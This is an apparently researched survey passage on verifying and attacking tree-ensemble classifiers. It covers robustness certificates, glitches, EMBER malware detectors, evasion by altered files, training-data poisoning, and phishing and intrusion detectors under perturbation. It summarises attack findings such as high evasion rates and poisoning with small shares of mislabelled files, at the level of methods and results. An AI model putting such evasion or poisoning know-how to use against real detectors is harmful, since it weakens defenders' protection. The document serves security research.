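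The difference was larger on problems that covered more of the input space. Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random problems for each of four data sets. Each problem was to find the highest score that an ensemble could give under various limits on the features. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees with three to eight levels. With 30 seconds per problem, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half of the upper bound in over 95% of the problems on three data sets, and in 69% on the fourth, a version of the HIGGS data. For merging, the share was between 3% and 11%.

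Veritas can also handle rules about the input and questions about two inputs at once. Devos and colleagues trained a model to predict a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description, then asked which few words would raise the prediction most. Adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. This exposes behaviour that the model's developers may not want, though it does not mean that the words would attract viewers.

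### Making verification easy by design

Better search does not remove the exponential worst case. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* demonstrates this with SILVA, an exact verifier by Ranzato and Zanella that follows boxes of inputs through the trees. The experiment used a random forest of 101 trees with up to six levels, 4,200 test images of the digits 2 and 6, and an L∞ budget of 0.015. SILVA left 434 images undecided with a limit of one second per image, 190 with a limit of one minute, and 166 with a limit of ten minutes, on a machine with about 100 GB of memory.

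Large-spread ensembles avoid such cases because their thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. An existing model is unlikely to meet this condition. In an ordinary forest, every pair of trees violated it, because trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on the most important features. Finding a subset of a given size that meets the condition is also NP-hard. The 2023 method for forests therefore moves thresholds as well as removing trees.

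In the modified LightGBM of Calzavara and colleagues, once a tree splits a feature at some threshold, later trees cannot split that feature within 2ε of it. Each tree adds more forbidden thresholds, so the booster may run out of splits and stop early. Because the tree-by-tree bound is exact for these ensembles under L∞, verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinary LightGBM ensembles and of large-spread ensembles built for the largest budget tested in each norm.

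| Data set | Ordinary | Large-spread, L∞ | Large-spread, L0 | Large-spread, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts against dresses | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| webspam | 99% | 99% | 96% | 96% |

Accuracy falls under L0 because the attacker can change a feature by any amount. No two trees may therefore use the same feature, and webspam has only 254 to divide among them. The restriction reduced accuracy more for forests than for boosted trees. With 101 trees and the largest budgets, forest accuracy fell from 98% to 88% on malware data and from 94% to 85% on webspam. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosted trees lose less because each new tree compensates for the weaknesses of the earlier ones.

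In return, the user gets exact answers quickly. On webspam with an L∞ budget of 0.0008, SILVA could only bound the ordinary ensemble's accuracy under attack between 61% and 97%. For the large-spread ensemble, the exact figure was 96%. Verifying the large-spread ensemble on 500 inputs took four seconds, compared with 36 minutes for SILVA on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On the digits, however, SILVA was as fast or faster, and Calzavara and colleagues could not explain why.

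The budgets in these tests were small. The largest L∞ budget for the digits was 0.03, whereas both Chen et al. and Andriushchenko and Hein used 0.3 for robust training on the same images. The near-zero loss of accuracy may therefore not hold at larger budgets.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

A certificate for one input cannot establish a property of the whole model. For example, a bank might need to know whether any two applicants who differ only in age could receive very different credit scores. An ensemble is sensitive to a chosen set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can have scores more than a stated gap apart. The verifier must search the whole input space for such a pair because it has no starting input.

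According to *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026), Ahmad and colleagues proved in 2025 that this problem is NP-hard and produced a solver that finds sensitive pairs in reasonably large ensembles. But one pair does not show whether the model is sensitive almost everywhere or only in a remote part of the input space, so Naik and colleagues count the regions where it is sensitive.

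The thresholds divide the input space into regions with constant scores. A region is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, and crossing no more thresholds than the user allows, can reach another region whose score differs by more than the gap. In Naik and colleagues' example, feature f₀ has thresholds at 3 and 4 and feature f₁ has thresholds at 2 and 3, which makes nine regions. When f₁ is below 2, lowering f₀ past 3 changes the score from -15 to 70. With a gap of 80 and a limit of one threshold, those two regions are the only sensitive ones.

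Listing every region is impossible for most ensembles, so their program, XCount, estimates the count in these steps:

1. Choose two settings of the sensitive features within the permitted distance, and remove the tree branches that they rule out.
2. Build a decision diagram, a compact graph that stores identical branches only once, to represent the regions where the two scores differ by more than the gap.
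3. Add a random sample of these regions to a running sample, after deleting any earlier entries that the new diagram also covers. This prevents double counting.
4. Repeat for every pair of settings, then divide the size of the sample by the sampling rate.

When the running sample grows too large, XCount halves the sampling rate and discards about half of the sample. At the settings Naik and colleagues used, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. If a regulator allowed at most 1% of regions to be sensitive, an estimate of 0.8% would pass, because the true share would have at least a 90% chance of being below 0.9%.

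However, the count gives every region the same weight. A narrow region between two almost identical thresholds counts as much as one that contains half of a bank's applicants, and many regions may contain no applicants. The limit on the change has a similar weakness, because crossing one threshold may require changing an applicant's age by one year or by twenty.

Counting is also much harder than finding one pair. Naik and colleagues ran 3,194 tests on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with three to six levels, allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each test. XCount finished 1,552 tests, or 49%. The best general-purpose counting program finished 721, and building one diagram for the whole ensemble worked in 153.

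### Glitches

A model can also behave strangely when a single feature changes. Every classifier has a boundary, so some nearly identical inputs will always fall on different sides. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for places where the output changes and then changes back. Suppose a university's model rejects an applicant with a grade of 8.6, accepts an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65 and rejects another with 8.7. An admission threshold could explain one of these changes but not both.

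Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, where x lies between the other two. The output at x must be either higher than at both neighbours or lower than at both. The size of the glitch is at least α if

min(|f(x) - f(x⁻)|, |f(x) - f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ - x⁻| ≥ α.

In the admission example, the outputs are 0, 1 and 0, so both jumps equal 1. The outer grades are 0.1 apart, so the glitch has size 10. If a function's output changes by at most L per unit of input, its glitches have size at most L/2. Tree ensembles have no such limit because their scores jump at thresholds.

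Chandra and colleagues show why ordinary robustness checks are not enough to find such anomalies. They ran Chen and colleagues' verifier on a published model at about 2,200 test points and found 258 robustness violations. At 35 of these points, the nearby training data included both classes, so a change in prediction was unsurprising. At another 137, the nearby training examples all had the same label, and at the remaining 86 there were too few nearby examples to judge.

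They also trained an XGBoost model on breast cancer data and found a glitch in how it responds to a feature that measures concave points on cell boundaries. More concave points usually indicate a higher risk of malignancy, but within a tiny range of this feature, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the example fixes the other 31 features at particular values, and a search over the whole input space can choose values that no real patient has. Some real relationships also rise and fall, so a glitch is a reason to examine the model but not proof of an error.

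Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, even for trees with four levels. Chandra and colleagues encode the search as a mixed-integer program, which also lets them search for the largest glitch. Their tool, Vikriti, handled most models with up to 1,000 trees, eight levels and hundreds of features within about 90 minutes.

Vikriti can handle ensembles ten times the size of those on which XCount often fails to finish. But its task is easier when a model has glitches, because it only has to find one, whereas XCount has to account for every region to produce a count. To prove that a model has no glitches, Vikriti would also have to rule them out everywhere. Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined, so their tests provide little evidence about how long such a proof would take.

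## Malware detectors built on boosted trees

A malware detector converts a program into a list of numbers, which its trees then score. An attacker edits the program and changes the numbers only indirectly, so a certificate of robustness to changes in the numbers may reveal little about what the attacker can do.

Much of the research on this problem uses LightGBM ensembles trained on the EMBER data sets. Anderson and Roth released the first set, which describes 1.1 million Windows programs, in *EMBER* (2018). *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) still calls LightGBM with EMBER-style features the reference detector. It also cites an attempt to prompt language models with EMBER features, which reached only 49% to 73% accuracy.

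### The features and the baselines

EMBER detectors classify a file without running it. Five of the eight original feature groups come from parsing the file's structure: header fields, imported functions, exported functions, the sections that hold code and data, and general properties such as size. The other three need no parsing and record how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, how byte values vary with local randomness, and statistics about readable text.

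Programs can import any number of functions, but a tree ensemble needs a fixed number of inputs. EMBER therefore uses a hash function to assign each imported function to one of 1,024 bins, so different functions can share a bin. The original version produced 2,351 numbers per file, while the 2024 version produces 2,568 and adds details such as digital signatures and parsing errors.

Anderson and Roth trained an ensemble of 100 trees with 31 leaves each, using LightGBM's default settings. On 200,000 files, the ensemble detected over 98.2% of the malware with false alarms on 1% of harmless files. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, detected 97.3% and took ten days to train, compared with three hours for the ensemble. Anderson and Roth call the data relatively easy because they labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it.

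In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. They trained a LightGBM ensemble on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. With 500 rounds and 64 leaves per tree, it had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.9949, although a table in the same paper gives 0.9969. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 94.48% of the malware. It therefore missed about 16,700 of the 303,000 malicious files in the test set and raised false alarms on about 3,000 of the 303,000 harmless ones.

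### Malware that antivirus products missed

The 2024 data set includes a separate "challenge" collection of 6,315 malicious files. When someone first uploaded these files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, none of the products flagged them. At least 30 days later, enough products flagged them that Joyce and colleagues labeled them malicious.

The ensemble's AUC fell to 0.9542 when it was tested on these files and the harmless files from the ordinary test set. This means that a random challenge file scores below a random harmless file 4.6% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for ordinary malware. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged files are malicious, fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722.

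Part of that second drop comes from the challenge test's lower share of malware. Only 2% of its files are malicious, compared with half of the ordinary test set, so random guessing would score 0.02 instead of 0.5. A fairer comparison uses 2,709 test files from malware families absent from the training data. Malware makes up less than 1% of that test, yet the ensemble scored 0.8992 on it, so the challenge files are much harder to detect than files from new families.

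Joyce and colleagues do not give a detection rate for the challenge files. The result also does not measure evasion by attacks aimed at this ensemble, because the files appeared before the ensemble existed.

### Why certificates for features do not cover files

An altered program must still load and do what its author intended, which rules out many combinations of feature values. Many features also depend on each other. EMBER divides the count of each of the 256 byte values by the total, so the shares add up to 1 and no edit can change just one of them. If a file grows by a quarter and all the new bytes have the same value, the share of every other byte value in the file falls by a fifth. The file size and the measures of local randomness change too, so a single edit can change hundreds of features.

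An L0 certificate against changes to ten features does not cover such an edit. An L∞ certificate does not cover it either if it changes the file size by more than ε, which even an easy edit may do. The L∞ box also contains many points that match no real file, such as those where the byte shares do not add up to 1, so a successful attack on the feature vector may be impossible to carry out.

The certificates still hold for feature vectors, so they cover any altered file whose features stay inside the certified box. But they don't bound how much of the file an attacker can change without evading detection. This applies to the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues, the bounds of Andriushchenko and Hein, smoothed stumps and large-spread ensembles. Cost-aware robust trees account for how hard each feature is to change, but they don't capture edits that move hundreds of features together.

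Some neural networks that read raw bytes do have robustness guarantees stated in terms of changes to the file. Some use randomised smoothing. Others take a majority vote over separate chunks of the file, so changing a few bytes affects only a few votes.

### Evasion in 2018

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on an ensemble of boosted trees trained on 100,000 files. The ensemble detected about 90% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacking program received only the ensemble's verdicts, "malicious" or "harmless", and could make up to ten alterations per file, chosen from a list of changes meant to preserve the file's behaviour. It learned from earlier attempts which alterations tended to work.

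The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 200 new files from each of four collections, excluding files the ensemble had missed before the attack. For comparison, Anderson and colleagues also chose alterations at random.

| Collection | Learned choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox adware | 19% | 18% |

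Learning made little difference. The largest gap was three percentage points, or at most six files. The rates may also overstate the number of working attacks. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files in a virtual machine, only eight executed properly.

### Evasion in 2025 and 2026

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) tested a boosted-tree detector against two newer generators of altered files. Files from the generator that picks alterations at random evaded the detector 36% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that learns from the detector's responses. Each rate is based on about 6,600 malicious files.

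They also altered harmless files until the detector classified them as malicious. This worked for 30% of the files with the random generator and 84% with the learning one. Such files do no direct damage, but false alarms can block legitimate software and make users distrust the detector.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report the highest evasion rates. They ran five generators, one of them in two configurations, against a detector trained on the 2018 EMBER data.

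| | Malware grouped by family | Malware grouped by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Detected before alteration | 42.1% | 73.4% |
| Detected files that evaded after alteration | 98.35% | 92.20% |

These rates are for a persistent attacker and an old detector. For each original file, Košťál and Jureček selected the best variant from any generator, judged mainly by the detector's score. They counted a file as detected only if its score was at least 0.871, a threshold intended to keep false alarms below 0.1%. They did not check whether the altered files still ran.

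The 2024 EMBER detector did much better, detecting 97.6% of the unaltered files grouped by family. The generators had relatively little success against it, although Košťál and Jureček do not give an evasion rate. The attackers in 2026 also had more tools and more attempts than those in 2018, and the thresholds and files were different, so the rise in evasion from 10–24% to over 90% doesn't show that boosted trees have become easier to fool.

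For *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same 2017 EMBER files, which makes the results easier to compare. They measured the attacker's budget as the number of bytes inserted or replaced, up to several megabytes, and attacked 5,000 malicious programs with up to 500 queries each. Their robustness score is the detection rate averaged over these budgets. LightGBM with EMBER features came first at 0.80, just ahead of a neural network at 0.79. The best network with a byte-level guarantee scored 0.62, although it faced only files altered to fool other detectors.

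The boosted trees have no such guarantee, and a stronger attack could lower their score. Even without an attack, they did worse on newer files. Their F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 on test files from the training period to 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022.

The choice of features may matter as much as the choice of classifier. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) tested several classifiers with eight attacks on 200 detected files, counting a file as evasive if any attack worked. Classifiers using EMBER features were generally vulnerable. Every classifier using manually selected features withstood the attacks on at least 93% of the files. A random forest using these features withstood all eight attacks on 98.5% of the files, but its AUC was 0.946, which is low for a malware detector.

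Boosted trees are also vulnerable when used to detect malicious Python packages. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), XGBoost detected 95% of malicious packages at a 1% false positive rate, but only 24% after their code was obfuscated to make it hard to analyse.

### From a detector to an antivirus product

An antivirus product may still catch a file that evades its static detector. Vendors keep their designs secret, but *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-stage arrangement. The product compares the file with known malware, then applies a static model, and finally runs doubtful files in an isolated environment to observe their behaviour.

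In this design, the static model has two thresholds. It clears files that score below the lower one, blocks files that score above the upper one and sends the rest to a behaviour check. An altered file that scores between the thresholds avoids being blocked by the static model but still has to pass the behaviour check. That check often takes several seconds, compared with a fraction of a second for the static model, so designers have a reason to run it on fewer files. The experiments showed that this filtering saves time but gives attackers more opportunity to evade detection.

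Košťál and Jureček's VirusTotal results are consistent with this. Most of the ten top-rated antivirus products they examined resisted the altered files well, although some other products were highly vulnerable. The versions on VirusTotal may differ from those customers use.

### Altered files in the training data

An attacker can also try to poison the training data by adding altered files with the wrong labels. Random label noise spreads errors over all kinds of examples, but poisoning can concentrate them on the files the attacker wants the detector to miss.

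Kozák and Jureček added altered files to the training data of new LightGBM detectors and measured detection of ordinary malware at a 1% false positive rate. A detector trained on only 2,000 files without poisoning caught 62.4% of the malware. At 10% contamination, the detection rate ranged from 59.6% to 63.8%, depending on the generator and on whether the added files were malicious or harmless. Some poisoned detectors therefore did slightly better than the clean one.

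With 30,000 training files and the same contamination rate, detection was 86.1% when the added files were altered malware, 83.9% when they were altered harmless files, and 86.4% when they included both. Kozák and Jureček conclude that altered harmless files are the more effective poison, but the difference is only about two points. They report a detection rate without poisoning only for the small runs. They also do not say outright which labels the added files carried, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of wrong labels from that of unusual files.

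Košťál and Jureček trained 99 detectors on each of their two collections, varying both the proportion of altered malware in the training data, from 0.1% to 20%, and the share of those altered files labelled harmless, from none to all. They then tested each detector on ordinary files and on altered malware that it had not trained on.

In the collection grouped by family, a detector trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered malware. A detector trained on data that included 0.5% mislabelled altered files, or 50 in 10,000, missed 92.8%. Both detectors had an F1 score of 0.996 on ordinary files, so a developer who tested only on those files would not have noticed the attack.

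Adding altered files with correct labels had the opposite effect. When at most 10% of the files were mislabelled, evasion fell below 26.1% at almost every level of contamination, but it rose well above that figure when 20% or more were mislabelled. In the collection grouped by type, where the unpoisoned detector missed 72.9% of altered malware, adding the files still reduced evasion when 20% were mislabelled.

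The detection threshold may explain why a minority of wrong labels does so much harm. Suppose the trees can separate altered malware from everything else, and 20% of the altered malware is labelled harmless. The trees should then give such files a malware probability of about 80%, below the 0.871 threshold that Košťál and Jureček used in their evasion tests. With 10% mislabelled, the probability would be about 90%, above that threshold. They do not state the threshold for the poisoning tests, but this calculation matches the result for the collection grouped by family.

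The benefit of correct labels may not extend to new attacks, because the altered files in training and testing came from the same generators. Anderson and colleagues warned about this in 2018. Retraining their ensemble on 1,543 evasive ransomware files reduced evasion from 12% to 8%, but the software that altered the files left recognisable traces, which a detector could learn to spot instead of malicious behaviour. The attacking program had also been trained against the old ensemble and did not adapt to the new one.

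The files in the family collection are also so similar that the unpoisoned detector trained on them found only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. The exact poisoning figures may therefore not carry over to more varied training data.

How easily such poisoning could happen depends on how researchers label malware. Joyce and colleagues label a file harmless only if no antivirus product flags it in a scan at least 30 days after its first upload, and malicious only if at least five unrelated products do. They discard the files in between. An altered file would therefore enter their data as harmless only if it still evaded every product after 30 days. The challenge collection contains thousands of files that evaded every product at first.

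## Phishing and intrusion detectors under perturbation

Phishing and intrusion detectors, like malware detectors, turn each input into a list of numbers before the trees score it. Two studies from 2026 got different results on how easily an attacker can evade XGBoost on such data. In one, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 30% to 46%, depending on the data set, over perturbation budgets of up to 0.3. In the other, XGBoost still detected over 99% of altered attacks at a budget of 0.5.

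### Random search against XGBoost

The low figures come from *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, which compares XGBoost with random forests on one dataset of phishing pages and three of network traffic. Each traffic record describes the number, size and timing of the packets in one connection, called a flow. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε standard deviations.

The paper's robustness index is the average accuracy over all budgets up to a maximum,

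RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max,

where Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at budget ε and ε_max is 0.3. For example, an accuracy of 98% up to a budget of 0.1 and zero beyond it gives an index of 0.33. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, had introduced the index for neural networks.

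Three attacks query the detector. Square Attack makes random changes and uses the model's scores to keep those that increase the loss. ZOO slightly changes features to estimate the slope of the loss. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted class to search for the decision boundary. The table gives the index under each attack.

| Data set | Classifier | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
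|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 97.7% | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| | XGBoost | 98.1% | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 96.4% | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| | XGBoost | 97.4% | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 99.8% | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| | XGBoost | 99.8% | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 99.8% | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
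| | XGBoost | 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

ZOO makes XGBoost look almost immune because the trees' scores are flat between thresholds. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps on the phishing data did not make it more effective. Averaged over five random seeds, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack was between 0.53 and 0.58 on each data set.

A detector that always predicted the more common class would have an index of at least 0.5. Under Square Attack, only the random forest for phishing pages did better than that.

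### Retraining on altered copies

The same researchers then used Square Attack at the full budget of 0.3 to make altered copies of some training examples, equal to 25% of the original training set. They added the copies to that set and retrained. The next table shows the change in the index under Square Attack.

| Data set | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | -0.049 | +0.383 |
| UNSW-NB15 | +0.156 | +0.075 |

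With retraining, XGBoost gained most on phishing, where its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 and its clean accuracy hardly changed. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, still below that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. The forest's accuracy collapsed at a larger perturbation than before retraining, but it still fell to 32% at ε = 0.167 and 7% at ε = 0.3.

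On phishing, retraining lowered the random forest's index from 0.769 to 0.720. The researchers suspect that copies altered by the full budget were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, but they did not try smaller changes. The fall may also be partly chance, since each figure comes from only 300 test inputs and the forest's index before retraining was 0.793 in the main experiment but 0.769 in this one.

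### An intrusion detector that withstood the attacks

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested XGBoost, a random forest and two neural networks on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used network traffic dataset. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of benign flows. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, such as the number and timing of the packets it sends. The other 40, including those describing the server's replies and the connection's control flags, stayed fixed.

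A query attack raised or lowered each changeable feature by the full budget and kept the change if the detector's score fell. These full-size steps could skip a narrow interval between two thresholds, so a second search took the thresholds from the trees and tried values on either side of them. Zaro also ran the exact optimization method of Kantchelian and colleagues, which can prove that no permitted change evades the detector. The table gives the share of attack flows detected.

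| | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query attack, ε = 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Query attack, ε = 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Tree-aware search, ε = 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | | |
| Exact program, ε = 0.5 | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% | | |

The exact program gives a range because some searches ended without a definite result. The tree-aware search's figure for XGBoost is just below this range, probably because the samples or the constraints on altered flows differed slightly. In any case, XGBoost's high detection rate is not due to a weak attack.

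Most of the altered flows were internally inconsistent. In some, the bytes per second no longer equalled the total bytes divided by the duration. When Zaro recalculated such features after every step of the query attack, XGBoost's detection rate at ε = 0.5 was 99.4% instead of 99.3%.

A third study, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026), helps to test explanations for the disagreement. It took attack flows from a version of UNSW-NB15 and moved them towards the average benign flow, without querying the detector. Moving them 20% of the way cut XGBoost's detection rate from 99.9% to 45.1%.

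| | *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* | Zaro | Atif and Ali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable features | all | 42 of 82 | 23 of 29 |
| Unit of ε | standard deviation | standard deviation of the logarithm | share of the way to the benign average |
| Altered inputs | both classes | attacks only | attacks only |

### Features the attacker cannot change

Zaro suggests that many of XGBoost's splits may use the 40 fixed features, but did not verify this. Fixed features help only if the detector relies on them. Having them is not enough to make a detector robust, since the convolutional network had the same 40 and still missed four fifths of the altered attacks at ε = 0.5.

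Atif and Ali's result fits this explanation. Before training, they removed several features that predicted the label suspiciously well by themselves, including the server's control flags and the connection's window sizes. Zaro's attacker could not change features of this kind. Atif and Ali's XGBoost was trained without them, and their attacker could change every remaining feature except a few codes, such as the protocol. Rerunning Zaro's exact program with all 82 features changeable would test the explanation directly.

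Attackers can change some features only at a high cost. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) notes that research on robust trees usually limits how much each feature can change separately, and proposes a budget based on the attacker's costs instead. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 30 website features, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Making a suspicious web form or security certificate look legitimate costs 2 units, while making a suspicious domain age look legitimate costs 8.

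XGBoost classified 96.5% of the unaltered sites correctly, but the median cost of evading it was only 2, the same as for logistic regression and two other tree ensembles. Of the edits, 82% were to three low-cost features. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing features rather than on the type of model.

One experiment used only eight features and did not let attackers give features such as domain age a fully legitimate value. Under these limits, about 19% of the phishing sites had no way to evade XGBoost, while every site could still evade logistic regression. The study tested only models with ordinary training, so its results do not show what robust training could achieve under the same attacker costs.

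### How scaling changes the budget

The budgets of 0.3 and 0.5 are not comparable. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* measures changes in units of the original values' standard deviation, whereas Zaro takes logarithms first. Network features often include a few enormous values, which inflate the standard deviation of the original values.

Suppose that 99 flows carry 1,000 bytes each and one carries a million. The standard deviation is about 99,000 bytes, so a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker add or subtract almost 30,000 bytes. A 1,000-byte flow could grow to 31 times its size or have a negative number of bytes. With Zaro's scaling, a budget of 0.5 would let its size vary only between about 700 and 1,400 bytes. The largest flow, however, can change less under the first budget than under Zaro's scaling, since 30,000 bytes is only 3% of its size.

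Zaro's real features vary more than those in this example, and at ε = 0.5 a typical feature could grow or shrink about fivefold. For an ordinary flow, that is still a far smaller change than the first scaling can allow. Atif and Ali's attack also tends to make large changes. The average flow in the example carries about 11,000 bytes, so moving an ordinary flow 20% of the way to that average triples its size.

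*Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) warns that using a single distance for all features gives misleading results on tabular data, especially for trees, whose training data often has no common scale. It proposes setting each feature's limits from the distribution of its observed values. The attacker could then move a value a fixed distance in the ranking of those values, regardless of the size of the gaps between them.

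Scaling matters differently for the phishing data, where many features take only two or three values. If half of the pages have the value 0 and half have 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations permits a change of 0.15, which is too small to cross a threshold at 0.5. But XGBoost's faster split search takes its thresholds from percentiles of the data, so a threshold could be exactly 1, and the slightest decrease from 1 would then send a page down the other branch.

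Such thresholds might explain why XGBoost did so much worse than the random forest on phishing. They might also explain why it gained so much from retraining, since the altered copies would fill the gap between 0 and 1. The paper does not report where the thresholds lie. No real page can have the value 0.85 for a yes-or-no feature, so this weakness would not help a real attacker.

Rajhans and Khawarey defend unrestricted changes as a realistic upper bound on what an attacker can do. These changes do give an upper bound in some sense, but negative byte counts and fractional values for yes-or-no features are not realistic. The later paper acknowledges that some of its altered traffic records could not come from any real flow.

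### The distance between the classes

Attack flows in CIC-IDS2017 might be further from benign flows than attack flows in the other data sets are. High accuracy on unaltered inputs cannot establish this. XGBoost classified 99.8% of NF-ToN-IoT and 99.9% of HIKARI-2021 correctly, yet its index under Square Attack was below 0.5 on both.

Zaro's own data provide similar evidence. The convolutional network detected 99.9% of unaltered attacks but only 18.7% at ε = 0.5, so the distance between the classes did not protect every accurate detector. A large distance could still have made robust thresholds easier for the trees to find. Neither paper measured this distance, although Vos and Verwer's method of pairing nearby examples from different classes could show the highest accuracy the data allow under attack.

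### Any error or a missed attack

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* counts every wrong prediction, so getting a legitimate page flagged as phishing lowers the index as much as getting a phishing page past the detector. A real attacker mostly wants to get phishing pages through. Zaro, by contrast, altered only attack flows and counted only missed attacks.

The index sets a minimum for the miss rate, although it does not show which kind of error dominated. The phishing data have equal numbers of both classes, so XGBoost's index of 0.362 means that its miss rate and false alarm rate, averaged over the budgets, add up to 1.28. The false alarm rate cannot exceed 1, so XGBoost must have missed at least 28% of the phishing pages on average. The same calculation gives minimums of only 12% for HIKARI-2021 and 8% for NF-ToN-IoT, so false alarms could account for most of the collapse on those two data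 sets.

Atif and Ali found that XGBoost missed more than half of the attacks at ε = 0.2. They left benign flows unaltered, so the false alarm rate stayed at 0.57%.

The detection threshold may also matter. Zaro's detectors separate unaltered traffic so well that they can use a low threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1%. To evade detection, an altered flow then has to look more benign than it would under the usual 50% cut-off. Zaro did not repeat the attacks with a higher threshold.

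The fixed features and the scaling have the most support of these explanations, but no experiment separates their effects. Separating them would require attacking the same XGBoost model under both sets of rules.

### Attacks absent from training

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. To check the substitute, Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors and tested them on the missing family.

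| Family absent from training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% |

XGBoost and the random forest were equally robust at ε = 0.2, but XGBoost detected only about half as many of the new attacks. The two neural networks' detection rates for new attacks averaged 26% and 23%. The botnet and web figures are unreliable because each test included only 221 botnet flows and 32 web flows. Without those two families, XGBoost's average is 53%, still far below its detection rate for altered attacks.

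A certificate covers only a box around a known attack, and in this experiment the box allows no change in 40 of the 82 features. A port scan that draws different replies from the server lies outside the box around every denial-of-service flow, however large ε is, so the certificate does not constrain how the detector classifies the scan.

A detector can be robust to perturbation and still miss new kinds of attack. Suppose benign flows have fewer than 100 packets and known attacks have more than 10,000. A single threshold at 1,000 separates them and withstands large changes in the packet count. Training then gains little from splitting on other features that distinguish attacks, so the detector misses a new kind with 20 packets. The random forest may do better on new families because its trees are built using random subsets of the features, which makes their rules more varied, but Zaro did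 not test this.

Mixtures of known attacks were no better as a substitute for new ones. XGBoost detected 93.4% of artificial flows that averaged attacks from two families. A version trained with each attack family as a separate class, which also flagged flows it classified with low confidence, detected 52.7% of the new attacks on average.

A detector can have a high area under the ROC curve and still miss most attacks. XGBoost detected only 10% of port scans when none were in its training data, although its area under the curve for them was 0.949. It scored most of the scans above most benign flows but below the top 1% of benign flows, where the detection threshold lies.

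Zaro found the same pattern on a second traffic dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, although XGBoost did better there. It detected at least 99.1% of altered attacks at perturbation budgets up to 0.2, and 71.0% of attacks from families absent from the training data.

Atif and Ali changed the network as well as the attacks. XGBoost trained on a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 detected only 3.9% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15. When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on the other dataset, it detected 3.4% of attacks with 36 features. After Atif and Ali removed seven more features, it detected 87% but also flagged 27% of benign flows. Both of these versions had an F1 score of 0.997 on the network they were trained on.
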